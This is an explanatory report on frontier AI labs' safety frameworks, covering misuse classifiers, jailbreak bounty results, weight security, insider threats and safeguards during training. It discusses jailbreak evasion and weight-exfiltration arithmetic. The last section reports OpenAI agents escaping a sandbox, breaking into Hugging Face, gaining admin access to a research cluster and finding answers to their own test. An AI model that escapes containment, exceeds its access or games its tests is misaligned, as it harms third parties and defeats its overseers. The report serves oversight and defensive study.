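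In October 2026 Anthropic announced closer access for some evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
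| 3 | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | As in tier 2 | METR |

Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish, but it can still redact information in narrow, predefined categories. METR can state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. The six can also talk to staff and see how Anthropic trains its models, so they have a better chance of finding evidence that was never included in a Risk Report.

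Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR has similar access, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, chose its reviewer. METR also lacks a regulator's powers and can only publish its findings. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. That conflict continues, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's November assessment of the company's research pace showed.

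### Scoring the frameworks

Outsiders can also judge the rules themselves. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported the score for each criterion with quotations and reasons. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best company on each criterion would have scored 54%.

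| Area | Median score | Score with every company's best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Governance has the largest gap between the median and the best, perhaps because companies can copy arrangements from other industries. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

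Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the probability and severity of harm it is willing to accept. Risk tolerance corresponds to the 12.5% line in the invented example. A developer that never states its tolerance still sets one when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders can't tell what it is or notice when it changes.

The scores are less precise than they look. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, that they checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that a company's practice may differ from its documents. They also took their standard from an earlier SaferAI proposal, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with that proposal about what a framework should contain. The study predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so its 34% score for Anthropic is for the old version.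 And because the study scores written commitments, a company could raise its score by making more specific promises, even if it then broke them.

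## Safeguards against misuse of released models

No safeguard stops every bad answer, so a developer that treats a model as able to help people build a weapon has to decide which failures its safeguards must prevent. Under Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, the danger is that many people with only basic training get much further toward a weapon than they could alone. Such a person needs help with one step after another, probably for months, so a single answer that gets past the safeguards won't take them far.

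*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that a novice seeking harmful help from a model needs detailed answers to the vast majority of their questions, and that those answers must be reliable because a novice can't check them. The paper calls a jailbreak universal if it achieves all this, since it in effect removes the model's safeguards. Anthropic therefore concentrates on stopping universal jailbreaks and accepts that some harmful answers will get through.

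This target suits the threat from many novices better than the threat from an expert who is stuck at one step and may need only one good answer.

### Anthropic's four layers

Anthropic described its planned safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. The plan had four layers, each meant to catch some of the misuse that got past the others.

The outermost layer is access control. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can ask the same question, and a filter that checks only the question can't tell them apart. Anthropic planned to vet partners on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work, then relax the safeguards for those who passed. By 2026 it was releasing its most capable model in two forms, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in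 biology and cybersecurity. Organisations can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions, through a Life Sciences Verification Program and a Cyber Verification Program.

This arrangement depends heavily on Fable's safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic had considered Mythos 5 too great a cyber risk for public release. If people could easily jailbreak Fable 5, they would have much the same model as Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the next version, Fable 5.1.

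The next layer consists of classifiers, smaller AI models that screen requests and answers in real time. They reassess each answer as the main model writes it, so they can stop it partway through. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted categories teach the classifiers what not to block. When a new threat appears, staff can change the list and generate new examples.

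If a classifier blocks a request to Fable, an older model answers instead. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the older model is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A legitimate user who triggers a false alarm therefore gets a weaker answer rather than none, so Anthropic loses less by blocking too many requests.

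The third layer is slower monitoring, which examines conversations after the user has received an answer. Because nobody is waiting, Anthropic can use more computing power on each one. In its 2024 plan, a model that needs little computing power would scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a more capable model.

Monitoring is well suited to the threat of novices because they need help over many sessions. If it had only a 10% chance of detecting each harmful session, someone who needed 30 sessions would have about a 4% chance of never being detected (0.9³⁰). These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the chances are independent and that Anthropic can connect the sessions to one person. The chances would not be independent if a universal jailbreak also evaded the monitor, because whatever worked in one session would probably work in the next 29.

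The last layer is rapid response. When monitoring or an outside tester finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic retrains its classifiers to recognise it. If retraining takes too long, the company can adjust the model's instructions in the meantime and refer unclear cases to human reviewers. It also pays outsiders for jailbreaks through bug bounties, to learn about some of them before attackers use them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the goal of making the company's own testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the bounty participants combined.

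All four layers protect only the conversations they cover. For example, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for its contractors for 11 months, leaving a gap in coverage that didn't require a jailbreak.

### Why one filter isn't enough

Harmful conversations are so rare that even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 10 of one million conversations are harmful. The first filter catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. A second filter catches 95% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

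| | Harmful | Harmless | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | 999,990 | |
| Flagged by the first filter | 9.5 | About 5,000 | 1 in 527 |
| Also flagged by the second filter | 9.0 | About 50 | 1 in 6.5 |

If the developer blocked everything the first filter flagged, it would turn away about 5,000 legitimate users to stop nine or ten harmful conversations. Human reviewers would have to read more than 500 flagged conversations for each harmful one they found. With a second filter, they would have only 59 to read in total, but the system would miss an average of 0.5 more harmful conversations.

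The second filter also lets the developer make the first one more sensitive, because a false alarm at the first stage uses only a little computing power and the user never notices it.

However, the second filter is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both filters wrongly flag the same innocent chemistry questions, most of the 5,000 false alarms remain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that two separate classifiers tended to agree with each other more than a separate classifier agreed with a probe, which is a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity. Combining the probe with a classifier therefore gave better protection than combining two classifiers.

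### What the published tests found

Sharma and colleagues tested an early version of Anthropic's classifiers through a bug bounty. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

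None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as an unrestricted model would give, the most successful participant got answers to only six, across all of their reports. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a classifier had flagged the text, and the software around the classifier had continued to show some of it. Developers therefore need to test the whole system.

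To connect this result to real harm, Sharma and colleagues imagine a process with many steps, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time is 0.6¹⁰, about 0.6%. They present this only as an illustration. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and it would greatly understate the risk if an attacker could complete some steps with partial answers.

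The main weakness of the test is that the early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A system that refuses so many requests is easier to defend, but nobody could sell it. The researchers then built a more practical version, trained it to block information about chemical weapons, and tested it automatically with jailbreaks kept out of its training.

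| Measure | Without classifiers | With the practical version |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | 86% | Under 5% |
| Extra refusals of ordinary traffic | | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computing cost of running the model | | 23.7% |

The refusal figure amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. A version covering the bounty's wider range of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic. The bounty participants never attacked either practical version. The 2025 paper shows strong resistance to human attackers in one system and low refusals in another, but not both in the same system.

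Cunningham and colleagues come much closer to showing both. In their system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. The system then combines the two scores. The researchers ran it alongside Anthropic's real traffic for a month, and it would have refused 0.05% of requests. In the invented example, it would send 55,000 of the million conversations to the classifier and refuse 500. If only 10 of the million were harmful, at least 490 of those refusals would be mistakes.

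They also ran bounties against this system and three others, using eight questions about weapons. In the table, a jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five questions in at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give, and as universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Refusals of real traffic | Computing cost, previous generation = 100 |
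|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier that reads whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The new system's clearest improvement is that it uses less computation. If the previous generation added about as much as Sharma and colleagues measured, the new system adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run a model, which makes it practical to screen everything.

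The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak. But if the system were no more robust than the previous generation, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one with the same effort. Skilled attackers may also do better than the bounty results suggest. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

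A successful jailbreak can still leave an attacker with a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreak techniques on Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. This loss of accuracy gives some further protection against novices, who can't tell which answers are wrong. But the difference between the two results suggests that someone may find a technique that barely reduces accuracy.

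### The cost to legitimate users

Fable's safeguards cover a much wider range of areas than the research system's, including penetration testing (authorised attacks to find weaknesses) and most biology research. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that less than 5% of sessions triggered a safeguard on average. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% figure for refused requests, because it is an upper limit and a session can contain many requests.

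Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. In early testing of Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with drops of 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology.

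A drop in the number of blocked requests could mean that the classifiers block fewer harmless requests or that they let more dangerous ones through. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's. To check this, an outsider would need the results of comparable attacks on both versions.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies on similar protections against misuse: making the model resist jailbreaks, monitoring its use, and limiting access to trusted people. Like Anthropic, OpenAI screens conversations in two stages. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's fast first-stage classifier checks for a topic, such as biology, while Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak or harmful content.

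Detecting a topic is easier for a small classifier and doesn't require it to judge anyone's intentions. But it also sends all biology homework to the second stage, which uses more compute. Anthropic's approach can pass less of the harmless traffic to the second stage, but its first stage has to make a harder judgement, and any harmful exchange it misses never reaches the second.

OpenAI splits access to Astra for cybersecurity much as Anthropic splits Fable and Mythos. But when a request to Fable is blocked, it goes to an older model, whereas Astra's safeguards can stop a developer's task altogether.

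Google DeepMind's framework lists possible measures, including training the model to refuse, moderating accounts, patching jailbreaks, verifying users and paying bug bounties. The company must combine them into a safety case before it makes a model at a Critical Capability Level generally available. This leaves more room to fit the measures to the threat than Anthropic's plan for CB-1, in which the company promises classifiers at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers. But Anthropic's promise gives outsiders a fixed minimum to check, while the strength of Google's safeguards depends on the quality of each safety case.

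### A better-funded attacker

At the novel-weapons threshold, CB-2, the attacker is a well-funded expert team instead of a novice, and several of the assumptions behind the novice safeguards fail:

- The team can recognise a wrong answer, so it doesn't need a reliable jailbreak.
- It may need the model only for the few steps where it lacks a leading specialist, which gives the monitoring fewer chances to notice it.
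- It can pay people to look for jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues' whole bounty programme paid out $95,000.
- Its members may have the qualifications and institutional links that a trusted-access programme looks for.

The last problem is probably the hardest to solve with better classifiers, because vetted users are allowed to bypass some of them. Developers would have to keep monitoring these users and check that they do only the work they described.

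Anthropic recommends that at this level even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. Its own, less demanding plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share ideas for early detection with policymakers. Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation to the industry continuously for CB-1, but does not predict this for CB-2.

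The higher standard doesn't formally apply yet, because Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but wants to know what test result would have changed it. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell how much time Anthropic has to build stronger safeguards.

### The November 2026 release hold

On November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had already delayed some launches.

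Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the release hold from another delay announced in the same essay, which moved early training of Anthropic's next model from November to January to allow six more weeks for staffing and technical changes. Amodei described that delay as proactive rather than a response to a particular risk. The release hold has no fixed length because it depends on when the classifiers are good enough.

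Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and said its safeguards were as robust as the previous version's. The two statements are compatible, because the same classifier can be adequate for one model and inadequate for a more capable one, which can do more harm when a jailbreak succeeds.

This makes the minimum in Anthropic's policy look too low. Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers at least as robust as those of 2025, but that minimum doesn't rise as models improve, and Anthropic evidently used a stricter standard when it decided on the hold. Amodei didn't specify that standard in his explanation. If Anthropic published it, for example as the number of hours of expert testing a classifier has to withstand, outsiders could judge whether the classifiers had met it when the hold ended.

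### Open weights

Almost all of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and most of the layers disappear:

| Layer | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Access controls | Anyone can download the model, including people the developer would have rejected |
| Real-time classifiers | Users can leave them out |
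| Slower monitoring | The developer never sees the conversations |
| Rapid response | The developer can't force an update on existing copies |

The same is true of stolen weights, except that fewer people have them. Publication is also irreversible, because a developer that discovers a dangerous ability can immediately withdraw the model from its own service but can't recall the copies.

The model's training to refuse harmful requests remains, but it is a weak defence by itself. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the bounty's attacks, about 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and about 14% against one trained to be harmless. Adding both classifiers reduced the success rate to 0.5%. These figures may exaggerate the classifiers' advantage, because many participants had reworded their questions to look innocent, which kept the success rate low even against the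 model with no safety training. But someone who has the weights can also train the model further until it stops refusing, and so may not need a jailbreak.

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights safely has to rely mostly on the model lacking dangerous abilities. It can, for example, leave certain material out of the training data, but it also has to account for attackers who later train the model on that material.

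Open models also limit what closed developers' safeguards can achieve. If a novice can get the same help from an open model as from Fable, further improvements to Fable's classifiers will do little to reduce the risk of an attack.

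## Physical and software security for model weights

Stealing a model's weights removes the same safeguards as publishing them, and the developer may not notice the theft because it still has its own copy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) also covers unauthorized changes to the weights. An intruder could, for example, weaken a model's refusals before its release. Google wants the same security to stop a model from copying itself out of the company.

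### Matching the protection to the thief

Developers cannot keep out every thief, so they must decide which ones to defend against. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both start by asking who would become more dangerous with the model and whether those people could steal it.

Anthropic used this reasoning to set the limits of its ASL-3 security in 2025. The safeguards were meant to stop activists, criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. They were not meant to stop state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten non-state groups with a state's resources and the ability to invent new kinds of attack. Anthropic expected its tests to confirm that the model wouldn't make the excluded attackers meaningfully more dangerous. A state weapons programme, for instance, already employs the kind of experts a novice lacks.

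This reasoning is weaker if the thief and the eventual user are different people. A criminal group could sell the weights to people who couldn't have stolen them, or a state could steal them for its own companies and then lose control of a copy. A single theft by a capable attacker could therefore help many less capable ones.

Both companies describe security using a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. Each level should stop most attacks by a particular kind of attacker.

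| RAND level | Attacker it should stop | Where the two companies use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Google's starting point for its misuse thresholds |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Google's lower threshold for automated AI research |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations | Google's upper threshold for automated AI research; Anthropic's recommendation to the industry for novel weapons and automated research |
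| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | |

ASL-3 doesn't correspond exactly to any level on this scale. It covers organised cybercrime, which RAND puts at Level 3, but only some insiders. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not the specific measures in RAND's report, which RAND offered only as information. Google can therefore recommend Level 3 without committing to specific controls.

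Google's framework doesn't give the security level the company has reached, though Google says its security may commonly exceed the minimum it recommends. According to a summary of the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, most AI laboratories are at Level 2 or 3, and reaching Level 5 could take five years of research. The summary is undated and cites no audits, so it is weak evidence about any company's security today.

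### What each control prevents

In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of the security controls it planned for ASL-3, many of which it already had. The physical controls deal with thieves who would rather enter an office than break into a network:

- **Sweeps for listening devices:** Anthropic planned regular searches with detection equipment, and extra ones after particular events or threats. A hidden microphone or camera could capture a password, or a conversation about where the company keeps its weights.
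- **Intruder tests:** Staff would search the premises for intruders, and testers would try to get in. This can expose a door that doesn't lock or a receptionist who lets strangers through.
- **Controlled hardware purchases:** Anthropic would buy employees' computers directly from vetted manufacturers and supply approved accessories. If someone has tampered with a laptop before it arrives, security software that the company installs later may not detect it.

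Anthropic has confirmed parts of the plan. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that by March 2025 the company had set up the in-house security team and executive risk council on the list. Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

The software controls assume that an attacker may already have an employee's password or a foothold on an employee's computer.

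| Control | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by more than one person | One employee, or a thief using one employee's account, copies the weights alone | Two people work together, or the approver doesn't check the request |
| Allow-listed programs | A malicious program runs on a staff computer | An attacker exploits a flaw in an approved program |
| Short-lived access | A thief uses a stolen account whenever it suits them | The thief waits until the employee has access |
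| Research tools that don't expose the weights | Researchers need direct access to do their jobs | An attacker finds a flaw in the tools |
| Scanning of outside software | Known flaws or tampered code enter through a supplier | The flaw is one that nobody has discovered |
| Decoy weights | An intruder goes unnoticed | The intruder knows which files are real |

Under the plan, an employee who needs the weights has to give a reason, confirm their identity with a hardware device and get a colleague's approval. They then get temporary access with only the permissions the task requires. If an employee needs access for four hours a week, stealing their account would give a thief access to the weights only about 2% of the time, provided the thief can't get a new request approved.

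Decoy weights are useful because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to open them. Most security alerts are false alarms, but someone who copies a fake model is very likely to be an intruder or an employee looking where they shouldn't.

How much protection a company gets from requiring a second person to approve each copy of the weights depends on who chooses that person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 employees can each copy the weights alone, and that each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of agreeing to help a thief. The chance that at least one of them agrees is about 18%. If a copy needs two people and corrupt employees can find each other, the chance drops to 1.7%. If the company instead assigns each approver at random and a corrupt employee gets only one try, it drops to about 0.02%. But a second approval provides little protection if the approver is honest but busy and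 accepts every plausible request.

### Slowing down the copy

Limits on outbound data slow the theft of model weights because an intruder who has reached the weights still has to transfer a large file out. Transferring one terabyte takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, and about 116 days at 0.1 megabytes a second.

The delay only helps if someone notices the transfer. The next table assumes, for illustration, that the security team has a 5% chance of noticing it each day. It also covers a thief who first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size, which may reduce the model's quality.

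| Limit on outbound data | Time for 1 terabyte | Chance nobody notices | Time after compression | Chance nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 94% | 7 hours | 99% |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 55% | 3 days | 86% |
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 116 days | 0.3% | 29 days | 23% |

Under the strictest limit, even a security team that is poor at spotting transfers will almost certainly catch theft of the full file. Compression weakens this protection considerably, so a developer should base the limit on the smallest version of the model that would still be dangerous.

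A strict limit on outgoing data is possible because text takes up little space. If each token takes four bytes, 0.1 megabytes a second is enough to send 50 tokens a second to 500 people. But a service with 500,000 simultaneous users would need 100 megabytes a second, and at that rate a thief could copy out a terabyte in less than three hours. The developer therefore has to limit each machine or group of machines separately, but a thief who controls many of them can send a piece of the weights file through each.

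An outbound limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive, which is one reason data centres need physical security. It doesn't protect small secrets either, since a ten-megabyte description of how a company trains its models would take 100 seconds to send out even at the slowest speed in the table.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

On May 14, 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing model weights. The previous version of the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

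Anthropic classifies insiders as "sophisticated" or "basic" by their access, not their skill. An insider is sophisticated if they have continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, and basic otherwise. ASL-3 therefore still required strong protection against basic insiders, but not against sophisticated ones.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two thresholds that then required ASL-3 security. For known weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. It argued that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights didn't significantly change that risk. For automated AI research, its main worry was sabotage by AI systems, which generally doesn't depend on theft.

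The argument about jailbreaks is plausible, because a jailbreak can spread online within hours and requires no special hardware. But it would justify less effort against all theft, and Anthropic still promised strong protection against organised criminals and corporate spies. Those groups could bribe an employee with access or take over that employee's account instead of breaking in from outside. If many employees could request access, the exclusion left a large gap in the protection against outsiders too, but Anthropic didn't publish how many could.

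The timing made the change look worse, because a company that relaxes a standard just before having to meet it gives outsiders reason to suspect that it couldn't have met the old one. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day of the Opus 4 release, made a similar complaint about Anthropic's abandoned promise to define ASL-4 in advance. It asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. Anthropic replied that its 2023 policy was outdated and that it had published the later revisions.

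The charge of secrecy is weaker for the insider exclusion, since Anthropic described the change and its reasons in the policy's changelog. But it called the revision minor, which is hard to accept because the excluded insiders had the easiest access to the weights. Anthropic did say it was committed to strengthening protections against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels.

Anthropic's current recommendation for automated AI research goes much further than the 2025 standard. Anthropic recommends that developers show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, couldn't use the model to do catastrophic harm. This covers internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product.

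### Google DeepMind's security levels

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each of its Critical Capability Levels and gives reasons for not setting it higher.

| Capability | Recommended level | Reason for strong security | Reason against going higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 2+ | Some of these weapons are hard to defend against | Those who would gain most are unlikely to be very capable thieves |
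| Cyberattacks | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated defence and other adaptation can limit the harm |
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | The model could do severe harm | The harm is slower, and society can defend itself |
| Substantially faster AI research | 3 | A thief could use the model to build more powerful ones | Much of the speed comes from systems built around the model, which the weights don't include |
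| Fully automated AI research | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more capable models | None; Google accepts that the cost to innovation may be substantial |

Google added Level 2+ to RAND's security levels. Until April 2026, Google recommended RAND's Level 2 for misuse. Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups, for example through background checks, a team dedicated to insider risk, simulated attacks by well-resourced hackers, and staff who can respond to an incident at any hour. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the insider measures as especially valuable.

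On paper, Google asks for protection against insiders at thresholds similar to the one at which Anthropic excluded the most dangerous insiders from its security requirements. The difference may be smaller in practice, because Google presents its measures as examples, and Anthropic's ASL-3 controls include an insider threat programme and simulated insider attacks.

At Level 3, Google may add measures to stop anyone from moving data out or getting access alone. At Level 4, it may isolate the weights, strengthen data centre security and reduce the number of ways into its systems.

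Google's reasoning on cyberattacks is the least convincing. The states most likely to want a powerful hacking model are the attackers that Level 2+ is least able to stop. Google argues that defenders will adapt after a theft, but they can do so quickly only if they know about the theft and have a similar model. A state that quietly copied the weights could use them for months against organisations that had neither advantage.

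Google also allows itself to use less than the recommended level of security if that still matches or exceeds what other companies apply to similar models. This makes sense when a similar model is already easy to steal elsewhere, because extra security would then protect very little. But if every developer followed this rule, each could justify its own weak security by pointing to the others', and none would have to improve.

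### Why Level 4 is a recommendation

For novel weapons and automated AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers have security roughly in line with RAND's Level 4. It presents this as a standard for the whole industry and says it cannot promise to meet such standards if its competitors do not.

Part of the reason is that if several companies have equally capable models, a thief needs to steal only the least protected one. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, three such companies each have a 20% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, and Level 4 security reduces a company's chance to 2%.

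| Companies with Level 4 security | Chance that at least one loses its weights |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 23% |
| All three | 6% |

A company that acts alone pays the full cost but removes only about a quarter of the overall risk. Thieves who fail there may try harder at other companies, which would reduce the benefit further. Google takes the same view of its Level 4 recommendation, which it says the whole field must adopt.

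The calculation still shows some benefit from acting alone, and that benefit is larger for a company whose model is ahead of everyone else's. If only one company's model can replace a leading weapons specialist, strong security at other companies does not protect that ability, so the leading developer has the weakest argument for waiting. A stolen model could immediately erase American companies' lead over the major Chinese developers, which Amodei has written is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks to tighten*.

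Anthropic also makes the required level of security depend on who remains outside an agreement to follow industry-wide rules. Developers and governments that credibly follow those rules wouldn't have to treat one another as potential thieves, so a wide enough agreement could reduce how much security each needs. Until such an agreement exists, the strongest plausible attackers include well-resourced states.

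On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It recommends Level 4 security for that threshold, but its policy doesn't require it to have reached that level. Instead, Anthropic promises to fund and complete "moonshot" research projects into unconventional ways to protect models from the world's best-resourced attackers, whom RAND places at Level 5. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

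### Anthropic's security work in 2026

By April 2026, Anthropic had launched the moonshot projects and replaced the goal of starting them with more detailed goals. The projects may still take years to produce protections that work.

Anthropic's other security work has produced more immediate changes. Better protection for the weights was one of the main reasons the company moved early training of its next model from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. This is good evidence that the company takes theft seriously, because a six-week delay is a serious competitive disadvantage when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay also suggests that Anthropic didn't consider its existing security good enough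 for the next model.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. This should help protect its training methods, which take up so little data that limiting outbound transfers does little to prevent their theft. A thief with those methods and enough computing power could build a similar model without access to the weights.

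Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI is now finding across the industry. Outsiders can't tell how much safer the company has become without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain. But if AI can find this many flaws, the same defenses probably protect less as models improve, because an attacker with a similar model could search for the same flaws. A criminal group that RAND would have placed at Level 3 in 2024 may now be capable of attacks that used to require a state's resources.

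Anthropic is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own versions, which Claude helps to write. This removes a common route for attackers, who can get into many companies at once by tampering with a shared component. It also replaces code that thousands of outsiders have examined with code that only Anthropic's staff and models have seen.

Securing weights is also harder if the model itself might try to steal them. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists weight security among the barriers against harm by the company's own models. A misaligned Claude that helped write the software around those weights could leave a flaw for itself or a successor to use. Anthropic would need people, or systems it has better reason to trust, to check that code especially carefully.

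## Safeguards during training and internal use

Most early safeguards took effect when a developer released a model. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used "deployment" to mean releasing a technology for external impact. The 2025 edition also requires safeguards during development, but only once a model reaches the Critical threshold. Starting safeguards at release suits misuse, because outsiders can't ask an unreleased model for help unless they steal it. But a model that can break into computer systems by itself can do harm as soon as somebody runs it with access to software tools, which developers do constantly during training and testing.

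*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave three reasons for strict controls on research in its November 2026 account of its safeguards. Models in development haven't finished their safety training or passed the reviews required for release. Researchers sometimes run them on a much larger scale than customers do, as when OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. And training involves a huge number of actions that nobody checks individually.

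Testing a model for dangerous abilities adds to the risk, because testers who turn off its refusals and give it good tools are running it in its most dangerous form before anyone has assessed the danger.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running a test of this kind in July 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents had broad hacking assignments and that OpenAI had disabled the safeguards it uses in its products. OpenAI expected the agents to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated software environment. They got out, obtained Hugging Face credentials, ran code on the company's systems and downloaded private source code. They did much of this within 13 hours.

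The attack reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026), and the agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says customer data was not affected. At Hugging Face, the agents found, among other things, solutions to the test they were taking, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

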